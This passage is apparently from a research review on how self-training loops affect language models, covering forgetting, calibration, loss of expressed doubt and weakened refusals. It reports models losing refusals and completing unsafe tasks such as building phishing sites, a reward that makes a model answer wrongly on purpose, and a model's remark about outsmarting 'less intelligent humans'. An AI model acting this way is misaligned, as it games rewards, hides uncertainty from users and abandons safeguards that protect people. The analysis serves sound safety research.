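| SDPO, moving teacher | 61.6 | 60.6 | 55.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

With a fixed teacher, SDPO learned faster than GRPO at first. Its score on competition maths rose from 33% to 56% after the first task, while GRPO's reached 45%. By the end, SDPO's score had fallen to 34% and GRPO's had risen to 57%.

The moving teacher blended in 5% of the student's weights at every step. The student trained with this teacher collapsed while learning to use tools and began to repeat the command for putting a box around a final answer. Maths and science problems had required the command, but tool use had a different format. Wang and colleagues think the student's use of the command made the teacher assign it a higher probability, and training then made the student write it more often. When coding replaced tool use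 as the third task, the student did not collapse completely, though many scores still fell.

Wang and colleagues also explain why samples from the current model weren't enough. The teacher has seen one particular solution, so it favours that solution's path and format over others that are just as good. In the earlier example, the model gives two correct solutions probabilities of 30% and 10%. The closest way to reach 80% accuracy is to raise these to 60% and 20%, with a divergence of 0.33. A teacher that prefers the second solution might instead give them 20% and 60%, which yields the same accuracy but a divergence of 0.77. They prove that a teacher's targets are never closer to the original model than the closest distribution with the same accuracy, and that any difference between the teacher's preferences and the model's moves the targets further away.

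This probably accounts for less of the damage than the experiment suggests. Following the original SDPO work, Wang and colleagues trained SDPO with ten times GRPO's learning rate and four times as many questions per step. Either difference could increase forgetting, and they didn't report a comparison with matched settings.

### Gains and losses on individual questions

Like pass@256, a benchmark average shows only the net change. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert et al., 2026) therefore compares models question by question, counting answers that went from right to wrong as forgetting and those that went from wrong to right as gains. The study covers nearly 30 pairs of models, each pair being a model before and after training, on 12 benchmarks divided into about 100 subjects.

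Some answers change by luck, so they subtract the amount of forgetting that guessing would produce:

F_chance = (1 − a) / (k − 1) · (1 − b).

Here a and b are accuracy before and after training, and k is the number of options per question. Suppose a model scores 70% both times on four-option questions, but 12% of the questions went from right to wrong and another 12% from wrong to right. Guessing accounts for 3 points of each, which leaves 9 points of forgetting and 9 of gains that don't show up in the average. The correction assumes that the model guesses evenly among the options and that its guesses before and after training are independent. If it favours the same option both times when it doesn't know the answer, the correction will subtract too much.

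Training pretrained models to reason greatly improved their maths and logic and caused little forgetting in most subjects, with culture and factual knowledge the main exceptions. Results were less consistent for models that could already follow instructions. Small amounts of reasoning data caused little gain or forgetting, while large amounts had varied effects. Models trained on a broad mix of subjects tended to gain more than those trained only on code, which forgot a lot.

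Harmon and colleagues analyzed supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together because the two showed similar patterns in their data. This similarity weakens the case that the training method determines how much a model forgets. But they compared finished models that differed in many ways, so their evidence is less direct than evidence from a controlled experiment.

Some apparent forgetting is a change in how models format their answers. Models trained on code sometimes put their answers inside a program, or gave a number when the question asked for a letter. They may have retained the knowledge, but a user who needs a plain answer still does not get one.

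The losses also vary by model family. *CapTrack* (2026) tested Llama, Gemma and Qwen models after ordinary fine-tuning in the legal domain. Robustness to unfamiliar kinds of input fell most, while understanding of supplied text hardly changed. Performance in other languages fell mainly in the Llama and Qwen models and barely changed in Gemma.

### Whether maths training helps elsewhere

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined more than 20 open reasoning models in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* and found that most of those that did well in maths did not transfer their gains to other areas. Models trained with reinforcement learning transferred their skills better than those trained with supervised fine-tuning.

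To control for other differences, the researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base on one set of maths problems in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning used correct solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B, and reinforcement learning used a reward based only on the final answers. The table gives averages over four benchmarks in each group.

| Model | Maths | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
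| Before training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 as the reinforcement-learning model's average for other reasoning, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.)

Reinforcement learning on maths alone improved scores on all three groups of tasks. Supervised fine-tuning improved reasoning but more than halved the average score on non-reasoning tasks, which included conversation and following instructions. The fine-tuned model had also moved further from the original in KL divergence, as *RL's Razor* would predict.

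Format probably also explains part of the difference here. One non-reasoning benchmark asks whether a statement is a hallucination, and random yes-or-no answers would get about half the questions right. The fine-tuned model scored 2.3%, so it must usually have failed to answer in the expected form. The experiment also did not include a version fine-tuned on the model's own solutions, so it does not show how a STaR-style loop compares.

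### Merging and replay

One proposed remedy is to merge the trained model with the original by averaging their weights. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* found that this reduced the loss of skills caused by training on human feedback. Harmon and colleagues had less success when they merged three trained reasoning models with their starting points. Two got worse, one severely, and the third made small overall gains with moderate forgetting. They merged only two models at a time, while some earlier work combined eight or more.

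Wang and colleagues partly reversed the forgetting in the SDPO model trained only on maths by merging its weights with those from before training. Training had lowered its score on logic puzzles from 81.6% to 74.5%. Averaging the two sets of weights equally raised the score to 76.4%, and keeping only the main directions of change in each block of weights raised it to 79.4%. The merged models lost about 5 or 6 points of the 24-point gain in competition maths. Wang and colleagues report these merges after one task, so it isn't clear whether merging could have prevented the decline over four tasks.

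Replay, which mixes material from earlier training into the new data, has stronger support. OpenAI used it with InstructGPT. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) finds that replaying pretraining text greatly reduces forgetting. Text that the model generates itself works just as well, which helps developers who have no access to the original data. In a self-training loop, the starting model could generate general text before the first round, and every round could then include some of it.

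*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why replay works. In its model, supervised fine-tuning on new data alone eventually reduces the probability of the old behaviour to zero. If a share λ of the training data is replayed old data, the old behaviour keeps a share λ of the probability. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty preserves the old behaviour without replay, partly because the paper assumes that the target for reinforcement learning already includes that behaviour.

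### Weaker writing in GPT-5.2

Skills can also decline from one product to the next because a company puts its effort elsewhere. At a meeting with developers in January 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman responded to complaints that GPT-5.2's writing was harder to read than GPT-4.5's. According to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*, he said that OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another".

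In this case, OpenAI neglected writing because it had limited effort to spend, which isn't evidence that self-training made a model forget how to write. Altman didn't attribute the problem to any training method, and the people who complained were comparing two different models. To show forgetting, OpenAI would have to compare one model's writing before and after a particular stage of training.

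## Loss of calibration and of readiness to express doubt

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. Pass@1 doesn't measure this. A self-training loop can therefore raise pass@1 while making the model more confident in its remaining mistakes, or less likely to express doubt.

### Measuring calibration

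Researchers either read a model's confidence from the probabilities it gives its answers or ask the model to state it. They often summarise how well confidence matches accuracy as expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, they group answers by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 45 right (75%), and gives another 40 with 60% confidence and gets 24 right (60%). Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

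A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence has an ECE of zero. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Developers can often correct general overconfidence after training by rescaling the model's probabilities with a single temperature, but this usually can't fix a poor ranking of answers by confidence.

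### Why a right-or-wrong reward favours guessing

Suppose a checker gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with probability p of being right receives an average reward of p, while "I don't know" always receives 0, so guessing has the higher average reward even when p is 1%. The model's stated confidence does not affect the reward.

If wrong answers carry a penalty c, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − c(1 − p). This is higher than the zero for "I don't know" only if p is above c/(1 + c). With a penalty of 1, the model should guess only if it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with a penalty of 3, only if it is more than 75% likely. Giving 0.5 points for "I don't know" instead of penalizing wrong answers also puts the threshold at 50%.

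Thresholds like these don't teach a model to report how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q with each answer and subtracted a Brier score, the squared difference between q and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The average reward is then

p − [ p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² ] = 2pq − q².

The expected reward is highest when the model's reported confidence, q, equals its chance of being right, p, and that maximum is p². A model with a 30% chance of being right gets an expected reward of 0.09 if it reports 30% and -0.27 if it reports 90%. Because p² grows with p, the model still does best by giving its most likely answer. It also gets more reward by guessing than by staying silent, so this reward teaches it to report its confidence accurately but not to guess less often.

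Some penalties for miscalibration can reward a model for answering wrongly on purpose. If a logarithmic score replaces the Brier score, an honest answer with a 10% chance of being right earns −0.23 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. Damani and colleagues tested this on a game of predicting random draws. The model trained with the logarithmic score gave an invalid answer almost every time, and its accuracy was zero, compared with 34% under the Brier score. On ordinary questions, the logarithmic score lowered accuracy by less than 3 points.

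### What the reward does to stated confidence

In their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where each answer requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the training questions.

| Reward | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on six other tests | ECE on six other tests |
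|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right or wrong, with 0.5 for "I don't know" | 62.1% | 0.31 | 54% | 0.35 |
| Right or wrong, minus Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The right-or-wrong reward improved calibration on HotpotQA because accuracy rose towards the model's confidence, which had been far too high. On the other tests, accuracy hardly changed and calibration got worse. Assuming nearly all of the calibration error is overconfidence, the model's average confidence rose from about 93% before training to nearly 100% afterwards, both on HotpotQA and on the other tests.

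That harm didn't clearly appear in other models. On the six other tests, ECE stayed at 0.48 for OLMo-2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and rose from 0.28 to 0.29 for Qwen3-8B. Damani and colleagues also asked the untrained and trained Qwen2.5 models for their confidence in slightly different ways, which may account for some of the 0.06 increase. The evidence that the Brier score helps is stronger, since it reduced ECE on the other tests to 0.20 for OLMo-2 and 0.17 for Qwen3. Telling the conventionally trained Qwen2.5 to analyse its uncertainty before giving a confidence helped much less, lowering its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

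### Questions that have no answer

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested whether models still say "I don't know" after training with a right-or-wrong reward. They trained four models on about 40,000 competition maths problems, each with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if necessary. They then tested the models on unanswerable questions, such as problems with a key number removed. On all three test sets, all four models refused to answer less often after training. On maths word problems, for example, the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 30% to 8%.

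As a remedy, they replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions written by OpenAI's o3-mini and rewarded the model on these only for answering "I don't know". The table shows refusal rates after ordinary training and after training with this mixture.

| Model | Maths word problems | Factual questions | Edited competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% |
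| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% |

The smallest model learned to refuse reliably only when unanswerable problems made up at least 30% of its training data. Training with 10% unanswerable problems usually lowered accuracy on answerable maths benchmarks by no more than 5 points, but the three Qwen models lost 7 to 10 points on a competition with 40 problems.

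The model may have lost some accuracy because refusing can earn more reward than guessing when the training mixture includes unanswerable problems. If a problem has probability u of being unanswerable and probability p of having an answer that the model finds, refusing earns u on average and attempting it earns p. In ordinary training, u is always zero. With the mixture, a model that can't tell whether a very hard problem is solvable may put u at 10% and p at 2%, and it then does better to refuse.

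Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge, because refusals also rose on factual questions. But their factual test contained only unanswerable questions, and all the answerable questions they tested were in maths. A model that had learned to refuse every question outside maths would have scored 100% on the factual test.

### Repetition without any reward

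Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, studied the effect of repetition alone by running a self-training loop that did not score the answers. Qwen3-1.7B answered the same 3,000 trivia questions in each of five rounds and trained on all of its answers, right or wrong. The researchers tested the model on 600 multiple-choice questions and repeated the experiment with three random seeds.

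Accuracy barely changed (57.3% to 56.7%), as did AUROC (0.711 to 0.704). The starting model was very overconfident, which a fitted temperature corrected. With the same temperature applied after round five, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 4.9 points. Accuracy on the most confident fifth of answers fell from 86.7% to 80.0%.

In theory, training a model on its own unfiltered samples shouldn't make it more confident. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 70% and another 30%. Training on the first answer raises its score in proportion to 0.3, and this happens 70% of the time. Training on the second lowers the first answer's score in proportion to 0.7, and this happens 30% of the time. The average change is proportional to 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7, which is zero.

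Two common choices upset this balance. The loop trained on each answer twice, so the second pass pulled the model further towards an answer the first had already made more likely. It also used top-p sampling, which drops the least likely tokens. With the usual setting of 0.95, only one token could be sampled at 73% of positions in the first round, because the most likely token alone had at least 95% of the probability. By the end, the share of such positions had risen to 90%.

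The entropy of the model's answers fell by about 20% per round with top-p sampling and repeated passes over the training data. It fell by 14% without top-p sampling and by 6% with top-p sampling but only a single pass. With a single pass and no top-p sampling, it stayed flat over the rounds, though only one run tested this. Training twice on a random half of the answers takes as many steps as a single pass over all of them, but entropy fell by 12% instead of 6%. The repeated passes therefore lowered entropy by more than the extra training steps alone would explain.

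Calibration worsened only slightly overall. With the original temperature correction, expected calibration error (ECE) rose from about 0.07 to 0.09 over five rounds, and fitting a new temperature didn't noticeably improve it. Some remedies for model collapse changed the model's confidence more than self-training itself did. Replacing half of each round's answers with reference answers from the dataset left the model underconfident by 19 points, although a new temperature, which could be chosen without labelled answers, largely fixed this. In a single run, training only on the half of the answers that the model was most confident in made it overconfident by 4.6 points, while training on a random half had almost no effect.

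In *Beyond Accuracy*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025; a different group from R-Zero's developers) reported growing overconfidence, with ECE rising as models repeatedly criticised and revised their answers. Most of those rounds were repeated prompting that left the weights unchanged, so they provide little evidence about self-training loops.

### STaR and EpiCaR

STaR's correctness filter discards the wrong answers that could teach a model when to express doubt. *EPICAR* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) uses those answers. Its method, EpiCaR, trains the model on correct solutions, as STaR does, but also uses every attempt, right or wrong, to train self-assessment. It shows the model its attempt, asks whether the answer is correct, and trains it to reply "yes" or "no". If 3 of 10 attempts at a problem succeed, STaR produces 3 training examples, while EpiCaR produces 13 (3 solutions and 10 self-assessments).

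Yeom and colleagues ran three rounds of each method on MATH. They measured confidence as the probability of "yes" when they asked the model whether its answer was correct.

| Model | Accuracy: start, STaR, EpiCaR | ECE: start, STaR, EpiCaR | AUROC: start, STaR, EpiCaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 3.3%, 3.5%, 3.3% | 0.841, 0.838, 0.871 | 0.525, 0.491, 0.573 |
| Llama-3-3B | 7.6%, 7.4%, 8.6% | 0.376, 0.382, 0.108 | 0.555, 0.562, 0.568 |
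| Llama-3-8B | 13.3%, 13.5%, 14.4% | 0.496, 0.494, 0.415 | 0.544, 0.570, 0.595 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 41.4%, 38.2%, 42.3% | 0.101, 0.124, 0.297 | 0.408, 0.430, 0.637 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 40.7%, 43.2%, 43.5% | 0.093, 0.273, 0.137 | 0.676, 0.765, 0.835 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 45.9%, 49.5%, 49.8% | 0.196, 0.179, 0.131 | 0.727, 0.710, 0.797 |

STaR's effect on calibration varied by model in Yeom and colleagues' results, although they describe the effect as consistently harmful. ECE nearly tripled for Qwen-3-4B, hardly changed for the Llama models and improved slightly for Qwen-3-8B. STaR changed the Llama models' accuracy by no more than 0.2 points, so it may have changed those models too little for any side effect to show.

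Even for Qwen-3-4B, whether calibration improved or worsened depended on the test. On the easier problems of GSM8K, STaR cut its ECE from 0.364 to 0.099. The starting model got 85% of these problems right, so overconfidence could account for at most 0.15 of the original error, and most of it must have been underconfidence. A general rise in confidence would explain both of Qwen-3-4B's results, since it helps on easy problems and hurts on hard ones, but it would not explain the smallest Qwen model's result on GSM8K. STaR raised that model's ECE from 0.445 to 0.541, and most of that error must also be underconfidence.

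EpiCaR improved the ranking of answers on MATH for all six models. For the four larger models, it also gave lower ECE and slightly higher accuracy than STaR, but for the two smallest its ECE was higher than STaR's. On GSM8K, it raised the ECE of Qwen-3-8B from 0.215 to 0.364. The model had learned to rank its answers by reliability, but its confidence levels were inaccurate. The comparison also favours EpiCaR, because its training included the kind of yes-or-no question that the test used to measure confidence.

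Better ranking reduced the number of attempts the model needed. When Yeom and colleagues weighted each answer's vote by the model's confidence in it, Qwen-3-8B trained with EpiCaR scored 58.0% on 500 MATH problems with 10 attempts per problem. After training with STaR, it needed 30 attempts per problem to reach the same score.

### How self-distillation removes voiced doubt

A reasoning model often writes words such as "wait" or "maybe" when it questions a step, and then tries another approach. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, studied what happens to this habit under self-distillation, where the teacher is a copy of the model that also sees a correct solution. (They are a different group from the Kim and colleagues who selected preference data.)

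The first experiment used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and 100 maths problems that it solved on between an eighth and half of its attempts. Unaided, the model averaged 13,054 tokens per answer and used words from a list of ten that signal doubt 182.5 times. When shown a full solution, it averaged 1,873 tokens and 8.8 such words, so their rate fell from 14 per thousand tokens to fewer than 5. When shown only the solution's final write-up, without the long reasoning before it, the model wrote almost as much as it did unaided and averaged 159.8 of these words.

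The researchers then fine-tuned one copy of the model on 800 answers it had written unaided and another on 800 it had written with access to the solution. All 1,600 answers were correct. The table shows accuracy on four maths tests not used in training.

| Training answers | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 37.9% | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| Written unaided | 51.0% | 40.0% | 87.7% | 90.9% |
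| Written with the solution in view | 20.2% | 12.7% | 57.0% | 65.5% |

Fine-tuning one copy of the model on correct answers written without help, which is close to one round of STaR without hints, did little harm. The other copy, fine-tuned on answers written with a solution in view, learned to write as if it could still see one. STaR's hint step carries a similar risk, although it shows the model only the final answer.

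Kim and colleagues next trained with SDPO, using about 14,000 maths problems and a fixed teacher that saw full solutions. On AIME 2024, accuracy fell by about 40%, while GRPO raised it from 54.7% to 56.0%. They don't specify whether the 40% is relative or in percentage points, but it is probably relative, which would mean a fall to about 32%. An appendix describes another model as gaining "around 36 points" from a starting accuracy of 67%, which must be a relative figure because accuracy can't exceed 100%. The same appendix lists drops of 12.1% for Qwen3-8B and 45.9% for Qwen3-1.7B, so the paper's headline figure of "up to 40%" slightly understates the worst case.

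Either shorter answers or less expressed doubt might explain the drop in accuracy, because the two changed together. To test the role of doubt more directly, Kim and colleagues ran GRPO with a penalty on the ten doubt words. Accuracy fell, though less than under SDPO. This supports the view that expressing doubt helps accuracy, but the answers also got shorter, so the test doesn't fully separate the two explanations.

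Self-distillation can still help when the test resembles the training problems. In chemistry, where the training set had only six types of question, SDPO learned faster than GRPO and gave shorter answers. When trained on 128 or fewer maths problems, it also reached high training scores quickly. But it did worse than GRPO on unfamiliar problems, and the loss in performance was greatest with the smallest training sets. Expressing doubt seems to be unnecessary when a model has already learned which method to use.

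Mixing 5% of the student's weights into the teacher at each step made answers shorten faster and accuracy fall further than with a fixed teacher. A more confident student produced a more confident teacher, which trained the student to be more confident still. Kim and colleagues also tested whether SDPO's higher learning rate caused the decline, a possibility that Wang and colleagues had left open in their four-task experiment. When Kim and colleagues cut the rate to a tenth, matching the one they used for GRPO, the decline slowed, but the model ended up reasoning in the same way.

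## Weaker refusals and unwanted habits

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as those for malware. A maths or coding checker doesn't measure whether a model still refuses them after a self-training loop. Refusals weakened in several experiments, but few of these included a control that separates the effect of the loop from that of ordinary fine-tuning.

### Absolute Zero before and after training

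Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested the models that Zhao and colleagues released after training them with Absolute Zero, the self-play loop that uses Python as its checker. They gave the same harmful requests to each trained model and the model it started from. The requests came from HarmBench (400 requests), HEx-PHI (300), SALAD-Bench (about 21,000) and RedCode-Gen (160 requests for malicious code). For the first three, the table shows the share of answers that an automated judge counted as safe. For RedCode-Gen, it shows the share of requests that the model refused.

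| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0% → 59.5% | 59.0% → 56.3% | 75.4% → 69.2% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.8% → 57.0% | 70.3% → 58.7% | 78.2% → 70.8% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 70.5% → 63.5% | 70.0% → 59.3% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 66.5% → 60.8% | 55.3% → 45.0% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

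Every score fell. Chance could explain some of the smaller drops on the two short tests, but not the drops of 6 to 9 points on SALAD-Bench.

Two of the tests measure more than a model's willingness to comply with harmful requests. The HEx-PHI judge scores answers from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and only a 5 counts as unsafe, so a model that used to comply badly will look less safe once it becomes more competent. RedCode-Gen counts any code as a failure to refuse, even harmless code. The smaller coding model went from refusing 50 of the 160 requests to refusing one, but training only on coding problems may have taught it to answer everything with code.

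The starting models also limit what these results can show. All four are pretrained models with little or no safety training, and before self-play they already gave unsafe answers to 18% to 45% of the requests on the first three tests. Self-play weakened whatever caution they had, but this is limited evidence that it would undo safety training.

Shao and colleagues also ran Absolute Zero themselves on the two 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps, testing them on HarmBench every 10 steps. The share of safe answers drifted downward in both runs. They conclude that the damage accumulates gradually during self-training. The curves fit that conclusion, but a long run of ordinary fine-tuning might produce the same decline.

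Zhao and colleagues noticed a different warning sign while developing Absolute Zero, which they called an "uh-oh moment". Llama-3.1-8B wrote, while working on a new problem, that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The proposer earns more reward for problems that the solver often fails, so the remark may be an overblown description of its task. A single example also can't show whether self-play made such remarks more common, which would require counting them before and after training.

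### Two agents

Shao and colleagues found similar declines in two agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using software. One, AgentGen, is Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct trained on planning tasks set in environments that a language model invented. After this training, its score fell on a safety test with 2,000 cases. Meta had already given Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct safety training, so this result is better evidence of lost safeguards than the Qwen results.

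SEAgent learns to operate a computer by practising tasks that get harder as it improves. After training, the share of 140 risky tasks in which it completed an unsafe action rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. For example, it had refused to put a horrifying picture into a video to frighten viewers, but after training it started editing. The unsafe share rose from 18.2% to 71.4% for phishing websites, but fell from 44.4% to 12.5% for tests meant to keep bots out. Each category has only about 14 cases, and the percentages show that the number of scored cases differed before and after training.

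Part of the overall rise comes from SEAgent becoming more capable. Its success rate on ordinary word-processing tasks rose from 4.4% to 31.8%, and an agent that finishes more tasks will also finish more harmful ones. A second measure avoids this problem because it is based on whether the agent intended the unsafe action. It also got worse in most categories.

### Chat models that used to refuse

Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, started with three small chat models that refused nearly all of 520 harmful requests. (This is a different group from the Liu and colleagues who developed ProRL.) They trained each model for 500 steps with Absolute Zero and, separately, with EVOL-RL, a loop for maths that rewards majority answers and encourages varied reasoning. The refusal rates under EVOL-RL were:

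| Model | Before | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 99.0% | 69.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 98.7% | 75.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 96.2% | 72.1% |

Absolute Zero gave similar results. In both loops, the models' refusal rates fell 15 to 20 points within the first 200 steps, then declined more slowly. In a run ten times as long, Gemma's refusal rate ended at 61.2%.

The exact figures deserve some caution because the paper reports the same final rate, 69.85%, for both Qwen3-4B and a larger Gemma model, and no whole number of refusals out of 520 equals that percentage. The figures could be averages over several runs, but the paper doesn't describe multiple runs.

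The proposed remedy, circuit anchoring, penalises changes to the parts of the network that do most to produce refusals. A tool called a transcoder splits the activity in each layer into many features, most of them inactive on any one prompt. For each feature, Liu and colleagues multiply its activity by how steeply the log-probability of a refusal rises with that activity. They keep the features that score highly on all three of the collections of harmful prompts they used, which leaves between 1.2% and 1.8% of the total. Each training step then changes the weights θ by

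change in θ = η · (g_task − λ · g_anchor).

Here η is the step size, g_task is the direction that raises the reward, g_anchor is the direction that would move the chosen features further from their original activity, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

To check that these features matter, the researchers switched them off in Llama. Its refusal rate fell from 96.2% to 48.7%, whereas changing the same number of random features moved it by at most about 8 points. The model still refused nearly half the requests, so other parts of the network must contribute too. This weakens the paper's proof that anchoring limits the loss of refusals, because the proof assumes that refusals depend mainly on the chosen features.

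In the tests, anchoring kept refusal rates above 95% with both loops, and the gains in ability were about as large as without it. For Gemma-2-9B, anchoring raised the final refusal rate from 69.9% to 98.5% and lowered the average ability score by only 0.1 points. In the 5,000-step run of the smaller Gemma, the refusal rate with anchoring was 95.8%, and the ability score was about half a point lower than without it. Adding a safety reward model instead of anchoring slowed the loss of refusals but also reduced the gains in ability.

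The main drawback is that models may refuse harmless requests. Liu and colleagues kept this rate below 18% on 1,000 ordinary prompts, which could still be more than one in six. A stronger penalty raised it sharply. The method also requires a transcoder for the model, and they chose their three model families partly because transcoders already existed for them. The paper gives λ as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another, so anyone repeating the work will have to choose it with care. The main results probably used 0.8, because the refusal rate in a separate test on Llama reached only about 90% at 0.5.

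### Separating the loop from ordinary fine-tuning

Researchers have known since 2023 that fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data can weaken its refusals. Liu and colleagues didn't include an ordinary fine-tuning run for comparison, so their experiment can't show how much of the weakening came from self-training.

The most direct comparison of self-training with ordinary fine-tuning is in an appendix by Shao and colleagues. They collected all the correct solutions from an Absolute Zero run and fine-tuned the original Qwen2.5-7B-Coder on them. Fine-tuning reduced the model's share of safe answers on HarmBench from 70.5% to 52.25%, a larger drop than with self-play, which reduced it to 63.5%.

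The researchers found nothing harmful in the training data and suggest that optimisation pressure may be the main cause. But self-play and fine-tuning both optimise the model, so that doesn't explain the difference between them. Stale data might explain it. Self-play trains on fresh samples, while the fine-tuned model learned from solutions written by later versions, and *Retaining by Doing* found that stale samples can cause more forgetting. The fine-tuned model may also have trained for longer, but the appendix doesn't give the amount of training.

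Reinforcement learning with a checker is more like self-training than fine-tuning on another model's answers is. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, compared the two using five sets of harmful requests. On average, the share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 points after reinforcement learning and rose by 24.75 points after supervised fine-tuning. They conclude that reinforcement learning with a checker preserves safety. However, on their largest test, with 1,000 requests, results differed between starting models, which the average doesn't show.

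| Starting model | Training | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning, maths (GRPO) | 62.6% → 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning, maths (REINFORCE++) | 62.6% → 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning, maths | 26.1% → 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, maths | 14.3% → 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, code | 14.3% → 14.9% |
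| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, maths | 9.9% → 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning, OpenThinker | 9.9% → 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning, s1.1 | 9.9% → 50.3% |

The average fell only because of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had few safeguards to begin with. The 32-billion-parameter chat model gave over 50% more harmful answers after reinforcement learning, an increase unlikely to be due to chance, but fine-tuning the same model did far more damage.

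Cho and colleagues also have a mathematical argument that reinforcement learning should preserve safety. For each prompt, the ideal update described earlier multiplies the probability of each way of answering by w = e^(g/β), where g is its chance of earning the reward. If s is its chance of being safe, the share of safe answers changes by

Cov(s, w) / E[w].

This is zero when safety and success are unrelated. But the argument treats every prompt separately. A harmful request never appears among the maths problems, so no reward applies to it and the ideal model's answer wouldn't change. Real models can change their answers to such requests because all prompts share the same weights, which the argument leaves out.

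### A loop that left safety almost unchanged

In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) trained five small chat models for 250 steps on competition maths, using the majority vote as the reward. They measured harmful answers on three sets of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. In 14 of the 15 comparisons, the share of harmful answers changed by between −6 and +2 points. In the other, it fell by 30 points for Llama-3.2-3B. The training did affect maths performance, as Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy rose from 24.0% to 37.7%.

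This study and the one by Liu and colleagues both used Llama-3.2-1B. Its refusal rate fell by 24 points under EVOL-RL, but in this study its harmful answers fell by 0 to 2 points. The difference may be partly due to the tests, since a model that responds to a harmful request with harmless nonsense has failed to refuse but hasn't given a harmful answer. The prompts, training data and number of steps also differed.

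The tasks a model practises may matter more than the self-training loop itself. When Khattar and colleagues added 50 harmless instruction-following prompts to the maths problems, harmful answers to one set of jailbreaks increased in all three models they tested. They suggest that the loop rewarded following instructions in general, including harmful ones.

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) also found in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* that the training task matters, but not in the way this explanation predicts. They tested versions of OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter open model, that had gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The pretrained model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the requests in one benchmark. The share was 10.3% after training on following instructions, 25.7% after code, 35.1% after maths and 55.7% after general tasks. These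 versions differ in both data and rewards, so the comparison can't show which caused the differences.

Longer reasoning may also lower a model's safety score without any change to its weights. Latif and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen3 with and without written reasoning. The share of unsafe answers was 1.7 to 9.1 points higher with reasoning, though the smallest of these increases could be due to chance. If self-training makes a model reason at greater length, that alone might lower its safety score by a few points.

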